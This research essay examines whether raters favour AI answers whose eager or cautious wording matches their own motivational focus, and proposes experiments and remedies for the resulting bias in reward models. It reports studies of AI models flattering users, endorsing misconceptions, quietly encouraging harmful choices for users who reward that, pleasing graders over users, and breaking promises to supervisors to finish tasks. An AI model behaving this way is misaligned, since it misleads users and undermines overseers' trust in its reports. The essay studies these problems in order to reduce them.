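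"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the sycophantic replies could not have won by agreeing with them. The raters had trouble telling a convincing falsehood from the truth, and that kind of uncertainty could also let framing fit influence their judgments.

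Newer measurements suggest a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
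| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Some of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred less agreeable responses. The three datasets used different raters and instructions, so the results do not show a universal preference for flattery. They also do not directly measure framing fit, since both savings answers agree with the user to the same extent.

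Experiments with live models show more clearly that people can approve of behaviour that harms their judgment. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship with the other person in the conflict. The two models took opposite positions on the user's behaviour, so the experiment tests the effect of agreement rather than framing fit.

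Naveed and Fain found a similar conflict between accuracy and approval. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. In a separate test in which a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic version did so 9% of the time.

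Participants may have disliked disagreement itself, or only how the model disagreed. Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately. If the problem was how it disagreed, matched wording might even reduce the pressure towards sycophancy, because Karl might accept a correction more readily if it addressed his concern with safety. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Controlling tone would help separate these explanations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments in which sycophantic, neutral and challenging models had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to users' views. A test of framing fit needs to do the reverse and present the same views in different wording.

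### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

The clicks were one of several changes. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much the clicks contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term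 feedback".

Users in small trials liked the new version. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The incident is mainly evidence about agreement and flattery, because OpenAI did not report whether users with different motivations received different wording. But it suggests that developers should investigate unexplained changes in tone, which may accompany changes in what a model will endorse.

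Sycophancy also comes from sources other than human ratings. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training, for nine comparisons in all. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

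These results do not rule out OpenAI's explanation, because the effect of preference training depends on the feedback and on what else the developer rewards. But they suggest that removing a bias from ratings may not remove it from a model. OpenAI fine-tunes on example answers from people or existing models, so a preference for eager wording could pass from an older model's answers to a newer one. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether framing fit reaches models this way.

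### Learning which users to please

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to treat users differently according to what they reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and encourage them, while still responding appropriately to the rest.

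In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, because the simulated users gave better feedback after going ahead. An assistant that played down investment risks for Ines would make the same kind of omission.

This study is more relevant to framing fit than the studies of agreement are, because it shows how shared training can make a model behave differently with different users. But Williams and colleagues simulated users who reacted very differently from one another, while Ines and Karl might differ by only a few percentage points in how often they reward eager wording. A model would need much more feedback to learn such a small difference.

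It would also be hard to detect. Standard sycophancy tests often missed the behaviour the model had learned. The researchers also tried using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Such a filter would be unlikely to remove either savings answer, since neither is harmful.

Information about a user can make a model more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited them to agree with an invented person. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Putting a long technical conversation between the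 invented person's profile and the message reduced the profile's effect to 3.87 points.

Of the measurements published in 2026, this one comes closest to showing that matching wording to a user can lead a model to distort content as well. It shows that models given a description of the user may adapt what they endorse to suit that user. However, the profiles did not isolate regulatory focus, and the researchers scored agreement without measuring whether the wording became more eager or vigilant.

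AI graders could create a similar problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for them. One rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps of training with rubrics that emphasised these values, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% after training with rubrics that emphasised their opposites. Twenty randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions, so the effect was not general. A rubric that rewarded wording suited to each user's motivation might also reward agreement, unless it required the facts and warnings to stay the same.

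A model can also learn to please its grader instead of its user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents stating, for example, that graders preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, and other copies on documents stating the reverse. Python treats the two kinds of quotation mark alike, so the choice resembles a frame-swapped pair. Across this and two other choices of coding style, later versions favored the grader's preference over the user's more strongly than earlier ones did.

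The same tendency affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

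If a model like this learned that its graders favoured eager wording, it might write eagerly for Karl even after working out that he preferred vigilant wording, and leave out a warning he would have wanted. It would then be putting the grader's preferences ahead of Karl's, which a test for agreement with users would not detect. Højmark and colleagues studied coding tasks with an automated grader, so their experiments do not show whether a chat assistant would follow human raters' preferences in framing. They caution that a model's attention to its grader may differ between coding and conversation.

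## Measuring and reducing framing fit when feedback is collected

No one has yet tested framing fit directly with frame-swapped pairs and raters whose focus is known, although such a test would be cheap by AI developers' standards. The test should come before any attempt at a remedy, because every remedy has drawbacks and several could make ratings worse if framing fit turns out to be negligible.

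### Writing the pairs

If a person wrote the eager savings answer and a language model turned it into a vigilant one, raters might prefer the eager answer only because the vigilant one read like a rewrite. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of biases such as a preference for jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. For framing, a model could reword an answer eagerly and then reword that version vigilantly. Half the pairs should be made in the opposite order, so that neither wording always comes second.

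Rewriting an answer can still change its advice, so people who do not know the hypothesis should list every claim, figure, instruction and warning in each answer. Researchers should discard any pair whose lists differ. A second group could rate each answer on its own for how eager it sounds, how risky it makes the plan seem and how firmly it recommends the plan. Even the savings pair might fail this check.

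The study needs several dozen pairs on different subjects. With a single pair, as in the exercise-advert experiment, one odd phrase could produce an apparent effect, and more raters would not reveal the mistake. Some pairs should contain sound advice and others poor advice, since fit might make people like a bad answer more or less. A neutral third version of some answers would show whether raters like a match or dislike a mismatch.

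### Measuring raters' focus

Most research on chronic focus uses one of two questionnaires. The Regulatory Focus Questionnaire has 11 questions, several of them about the past, such as whether people broke their parents' rules while growing up. The General Regulatory Focus Measure, usually called Lockwood's scale, has 18 statements about present aims and worries. People rate from 1 to 9 how true each statement is of them, according to UBC Sauder's *General Regulatory Focus Measure (GRFM)*.

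Researchers judge such scales partly by internal consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to the questions on one scale agree. A value of 1 is perfect, and many researchers want at least .7. The figures for the first questionnaire come from *Gain +1 or Avoid −1* (Schmalbach, Zenger and colleagues, 2017), which tested a German translation. The figures for Lockwood's scale come from *Need for Cognition Is Positively Related to Promotion Focus* (Oiknine, Pollard and colleagues, 2021), which left out four statements about school.

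| Questionnaire | Promotion | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, original | .73 | .80 |
| Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, German version, 1,024 people | .61 | .78 |
| Lockwood's scale, original | .81 | .75 |
| Lockwood's scale without school statements, 853 people | .82 | .71 |

Scores on the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire are also fairly stable. *Genetic moderation of the association between regulatory focus and reward responsiveness* reports a correlation of about .79 between scores taken two months apart. Both questionnaires are reliable enough to compare groups of raters, but not to classify individual raters like Ines or Karl with much confidence.

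More seriously, the two questionnaires do not measure the same thing. Summerville and Roese (2008), in *Self-report measures of individual differences in regulatory focus*, found them "largely uncorrelated". They suggest that one questionnaire defines focus by contrasting a person's ideals with their duties, while the other contrasts pursuing gains with avoiding losses. Karl could therefore be prevention-focused on one questionnaire and not on the other.

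Lockwood's scale, which follows the second definition, seems the better choice for answers about moving forward or not falling behind. It also resembles the questionnaire in the exercise-advert experiment, so the results would be easier to compare. *A new measure of regulatory focus* (Fuglestad, Volz and colleagues, 2024) offers a newer scale, developed with 14 samples totalling 4,867 people. A study could include all three scales if the researchers said in advance which one would decide the main result, so that they couldn't try each in turn and report whichever worked.

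Oiknine and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking score higher on the promotion part of Lockwood's scale (r = .36) and lower on the prevention part (r = −.21). If researchers standardise the two scores and subtract one from the other, the result correlates at about .40 with enjoyment of thinking. Ines might then prefer an answer because of how much she enjoys thinking, rather than because of her promotion or prevention focus. Researchers should measure enjoyment of thinking too, and check whether the effect of focus remains after accounting for it.

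Raters should fill in the questionnaires on a different day from the rating task. Otherwise, the questionnaires' statements about hopes and failures might change how they read the AI responses. Asking raters a few questions about their current focus before and after the task would show whether the session had shifted it.

### The rating task

Each rater would see two answers side by side in random order, pick one, and mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers should mix in ordinary comparisons between answers with different content to make the purpose less obvious. The instructions should ask which answer would help the user more, without mentioning achievements or mistakes.

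Every frame-swapped pair contains one eager and one vigilant answer, so the interaction between framing and rater focus appears as a slope. The share of eager choices should rise as a rater's promotion focus increases relative to their prevention focus. The analysis should also test the promotion and prevention scores separately, because a difference score doesn't show whether a rater is high or low on both.

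Which answer raters choose is a safer main outcome than how strongly they prefer it. Cabooter, Weijters and Warlop (2025), in *Self-regulatory focus*, found that promotion-focused people are more inclined to pick the ends of a rating scale. Suppose all raters choose the eager answer and prefer it only slightly, but promotion-focused raters mark this as three points on a five-point scale of preference and other raters mark it as one. The eager answer would then appear to have a stronger advantage among promotion-focused raters even if framing fit did not exist.

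A questionnaire cannot show that focus causes the preference, because Ines and Karl may also differ in age, income and much else. In a second part of the study, researchers could randomly assign raters to write about their hopes or their duties before they start. An effect here would be better evidence that focus is a cause, and this part would also show whether rating instructions could shift the preferences of a whole workforce. The study still needs the questionnaire because random assignment would not show how much lasting differences between raters matter.

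### How many raters

For a study with one pair per rater to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ at the usual significance level, the number of raters should be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

This gives about 540 raters for a correlation of .12, the estimate from the exercise adverts, and about 270 for .17, the average from experiments that measured people's motives. Both sample sizes assume that researchers use the strength of each preference. If they use only which response each rater chose, a correlation of .12 shrinks to about .096 and the study needs about 850 raters.

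Unreliable questionnaires also raise the number of raters a study needs. The original figures for the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire imply a reliability of about .70 for the difference between its two scores. A true correlation of .15 would then appear as about .13, and the study would need about 490 raters instead of 350.

Adding pairs helps, because a rater's average over many pairs reflects their lasting taste better than one judgment does. If each rater judges $k$ pairs, the correlation between focus and that average is

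$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between one rater's preferences on different pairs. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for frame-swapped pairs, so the table gives the number of raters for two possible values.

| Pairs per rater | r = .12, ρ = .1 | r = .12, ρ = .3 | r = .17, ρ = .1 | r = .17, ρ = .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 540 | 270 | 270 |
| 5 | 150 | 240 | 75 | 115 |
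| 10 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 75 | 180 | 35 | 90 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten pairs, and raters may notice the pattern or get tired after that. The table's estimates for the smallest samples are too optimistic because the formula assumes that framing fit is equally strong on every subject.

A sensible plan would be to have 540 raters judge ten pairs each. This could detect a correlation of about .05 to .07 for a single pair, so a null result would be informative, and it would leave enough data to compare subjects. Paying each rater £12 an hour for half an hour would cost about £3,200.

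### Pairs that differ in quality

A developer may not care much if framing fit only affects the choice between two answers that give the same advice, but it matters more if it can make a rater choose a worse answer. To test whether it can, researchers could remove something useful from one savings answer, such as a reminder to check for withdrawal penalties. A separate group of raters would first compare the full and shortened answers in neutral wording, to measure how much the missing sentence matters.

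Suppose 62% of that group choose the full answer, which corresponds to a quality gap of 0.5 on the reward model's scale. If the strength of framing fit ($\varphi$) is 0.3, Ines should choose the full answer 69% of the time when it has the eager wording, but only 55% of the time when it has the vigilant wording. For Karl, the two percentages should be swapped. If the quality gap were only 0.2, Ines would choose the shortened eager answer slightly more than half the time.

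This design expresses the strength of framing fit as an equivalent difference in quality, which is more useful to a developer than a correlation. Framing fit that matters as much as a missing reminder about penalties may deserve attention, but if it matters only as much as a missing comma, it probably doesn't. Some pairs should include a plain error, such as saying that 24 payments of £250 add up to £6,500, so that nobody can dispute which answer is worse.

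### Telling raters where the feeling comes from

Nobody has tested a remedy for framing fit, so the case for each proposed remedy rests on how it should work and on evidence about other biases. The easiest remedy is to tell raters that an answer can feel right because its wording suits them. In one of the early message experiments, a hint about the source of the feeling removed the effect of fit on opinions.

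A developer could add the hint to the instructions in one or two sentences. However, the feeling in that experiment came from an earlier task, so participants could easily set it aside. In the savings pair it would come from the answer itself, and Karl may not be able to separate the two. He may also forget the hint after an hour, or start choosing eager answers to prove that he is fair. A warning about bias might also put raters into a prevention focus. If fit works by making an answer easier to read, a hint about feelings might not address the cause.

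### Training raters and changing the question

Developers could instead change how raters make their judgments. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a simple delivery game to test three ways of doing this. Participants learned how a vehicle on a grid won and lost points, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to get them to judge each path either by the points earned along it or by how close its decisions came to the best possible play.

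| Method | People per group | Judging by points | Judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant score beside each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training people to use the rule | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training people, then switching to another game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

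The last method replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or decision-making. In a further test, the game included tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. A question meant to make people consider where each path would leave them had no significant effect on how much they considered this, but it did make them judge more by the quality of decisions. The wording of a question can therefore change ratings in unintended ways.

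Following the rule more closely did not always produce better training data. People trained to judge by points did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from the untrained group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of learning from points alone. They also suspect that training in the more difficult rule tired people out, which would explain why that training did not carry over to another game.

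These results come from small groups and a task with a known scoring system. Savings advice has no such system, so a developer could not show Ines the correct score. But they could train raters on frame-swapped pairs, asking them to mark a tie whenever two answers give the same advice and correcting them when they pick a winner. The developer could also change the question to "Which answer gives the better advice, whatever its tone?"

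Training would take paid time, and its effect might fade or fail to carry over from prompts about savings to prompts about health. The question costs almost nothing, but the grid experiments suggest that its effect would be small. Raters may also learn to call a tie whenever they notice a difference in tone, and so miss a real difference in content.

### Rewording answers before rating

A developer could also have a language model rewrite both answers in plain, neutral wording before raters see them. Neither answer would then sound more eager than the other, so any difference in framing fit should disappear. The developer could then attach the raters' choice to the original answers. Since the original wording could not have influenced that choice, the reward model should learn to give the wording little weight.

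The method requires generating two extra pieces of text per comparison and checking that the rewriting has not dropped a warning. It cannot help with thumbs-up clicks, because users have to see the answer they are judging.

The main weakness of showing raters only neutral wording is that tone sometimes matters. Someone whose father has just died should not get a cold, formal answer, and a model can't learn that from these raters' judgments. A developer could limit the method to factual and practical questions and collect judgments of tone separately.

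### Scoring qualities separately

A rubric would ask raters to score accuracy, completeness, coverage of risks and tone separately. The developer could then decide how much tone should count. A rubric also reduces ambiguity. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same rater a question twice would not reveal the disagreement.

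Giving four scores takes longer than making one choice, and a rater's reaction to the wording may affect all four. Crowdworkers have overlooked more errors in assertive answers, which suggests that tone can influence judgments of accuracy. Separate scores also bring back the problem that promotion-focused people use the ends of a scale more. Developers could adjust for each rater's usual range, but that would require many ratings from each person.

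The proposed experiment could test a rubric directly. Both savings answers contain the same facts, so their accuracy scores should be equal. If Karl gives the vigilant answer a higher accuracy score and Ines does the opposite, framing fit is still affecting the most important score despite the rubric.

### Balancing the pool of raters

Framing fit should cancel out in an evenly split pool, so a developer could recruit equal numbers from each group or give more weight to the smaller one. In a pool of 1,000 raters, 700 of them promotion-focused, weighting the two groups equally would leave the equivalent of about 840 independent votes, which is a modest loss.

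The calculation assumes that the developer knows each rater's focus. If a questionnaire classifies raters correctly 75% of the time and the developer gives equal weight to the two groups it identifies, the share of weighted votes from promotion-focused people would fall only from 70% to about 66%.

Balancing by age or gender would probably do even less. In the German sample, women scored higher than men on prevention, 3.47 against 3.24, but the gap was less than a third of the typical spread between people. Women and men had almost the same average promotion scores. A pool balanced on one questionnaire may be unbalanced on the other. Even a perfectly balanced pool would not help if the reward model took the user's focus into account.

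### Repeating and rewording comparisons

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters respond consistently when they see the same item again, when its wording or the order changes, and when different items concern the same value. Because checking a whole dataset would be expensive, they suggest using a small subset. How small the subset can be is still an open question, as is whether filtering or reweighting raters by these checks improves the reward model.

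Showing a rater the same comparison twice would miss framing fit, so it would be more useful to swap the frames the second time. Suppose one answer recommends a savings account and the other recommends paying off a credit card. Karl first sees the savings account in vigilant wording and the credit card in eager wording, and a few weeks later he sees them with the wordings swapped. If he picks the vigilant answer both times, he has chosen different advice each time, and the wording is a likely reason.

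This check requires no questionnaire, but it needs a lot of data. If Karl picks the vigilant answer in 54% of frame-swapped pairs, a developer would need about 1,200 of his choices to have an 80% chance of detecting his lean. The method is practical for estimating how much wording affects a large group, but much less practical for identifying which individual raters have a lean.

### Adjusting for rater and frame

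A developer could also leave the ratings alone and account for framing fit in the statistical model:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(r(x,A) - r(x,B) + (a + \varphi f_i)\,\tfrac{s_A - s_B}{2}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is +1 for an eager answer and −1 for a vigilant one, and the other symbols are defined as before. The extra term accounts for how wording affects rater $i$. After fitting the model, the developer keeps the reward $r$ and discards the extra term.

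Ghafouri and colleagues discuss models with terms for individual raters as an objection to their argument. They reply that such terms treat having no opinion, forming one on the spot and misunderstanding the question as the same kind of noise. This reply is weaker for framing fit, which has a definite form that one term can describe.

Estimating the term from ordinary ratings would be risky, because real answers with vigilant wording tend to contain more warnings. The estimated effect of tone could then include the value of those warnings, and discarding the term would remove the reward for including them. It is safer to estimate $a$ and $\varphi$ from frame-swapped pairs and apply those values to the main dataset. That requires a program to label the framing of every answer, and labeling errors would weaken the correction.

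The developer must also decide what to do with $a$, the shared liking for eager wording. Discarding it removes reasonable preferences, such as a general feeling that cautious language suits an emergency fund, but keeping it can preserve the bias. If the developer sets the zero point of $f$ at the raters' average focus, a promotion-focused pool's extra liking for eager wording becomes part of $a$ and stays in the reward. A better zero point would be the average focus of the assistant's users, which the developer would also have to measure.

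### Correcting the reward model with counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the best evidence on the last remedy, training a reward model on pairs that contradict its bias. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of the feature, and collected three human judgments per pair. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for the first four features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required technical knowledge.

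They then tested four reward models trained on the same public data. On average, the models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. The models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the answer with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models favored lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Three commercial language models used as judges chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about half for people.

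To look for a cause, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it, and answers with lists won 65.5% of the time against answers without them. The imbalance for jargon is slight and close to what framing fit might produce, but it may be enough to affect a reward model. The researchers did not train a model on data without the imbalance, so the study does not prove that the imbalance caused the bias.

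To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also added ordinary comparisons to keep the data realistic. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

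| Feature | Change in how often the models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

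The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly, though both intervals include zero. The reward models had not been overvaluing these two features, so the correction went too far. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

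The study covered only single questions in English. The researchers did not use the corrected reward models to train an assistant, so it is unknown whether the correction would persist through that training.

To reduce framing fit, each human comparison could appear twice in the reward model's training data, once with the winner in eager wording and the loser in vigilant wording, and once with the wordings swapped. The same advice would then win in both wordings. Bharadwaj and colleagues always put the unwanted feature in the losing answer, but neither eager nor vigilant wording is a fault. If a developer always made the vigilant answer lose, the reward model would learn to give cautious answers lower scores.

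A developer could also add frame-swapped pairs labelled as ties, for which the loss is lowest when both answers get the same score. This would correct small biases only weakly. A score gap of 0.08 raises the loss on a tied pair by about 0.0008, from a minimum of 0.693, so the developer would need many such pairs or have to weight them more heavily. If the reward model also receives information about the user, the ties must cover both users like Ines and users like Karl. Otherwise, the model could give the two answers equal scores on average but still score one higher for users like Ines and the other higher for users like Karl.

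Both methods could remove preferences for tone that developers want to keep, much as the original correction went too far on lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues' measure of success is also unsuitable for framing fit, because it treats the majority of human judges as correct. If most judges leaned towards promotion, their shared bias would count as the right answer. A developer would instead have to check whether responses with equal content receive equal scores.

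### Keeping psychological profiles of raters

Some of these remedies require a record of each rater's focus, which is sensitive information. The Regulatory Focus Questionnaire asks people about their childhood and whether they get what they want from life. An employer could use the answers to decide who gets work, and raters who suspected this might give whatever answers seemed safest, making the scores less accurate.

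A developer that collects these records to reduce framing fit could also use them to exploit it. A reward model trained on focus scores linked to choices between eager and vigilant answers could learn which wording appeals to which kind of person. The developer could then estimate users' focus from their messages and word answers to match. Estimating each rater's taste from their choices avoids the questionnaire, but the estimate is still a psychological profile, and the rater may not know it exists.

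The proposed experiment can avoid most of this risk because it needs focus scores only from volunteers, and only until the analysis is finished. An outside research group could keep the scores, tell the developer how strong framing fit is across the whole sample, and then delete them. Balancing a pool by focus offers less protection because every rater's score has to be kept for as long as the rater works there.
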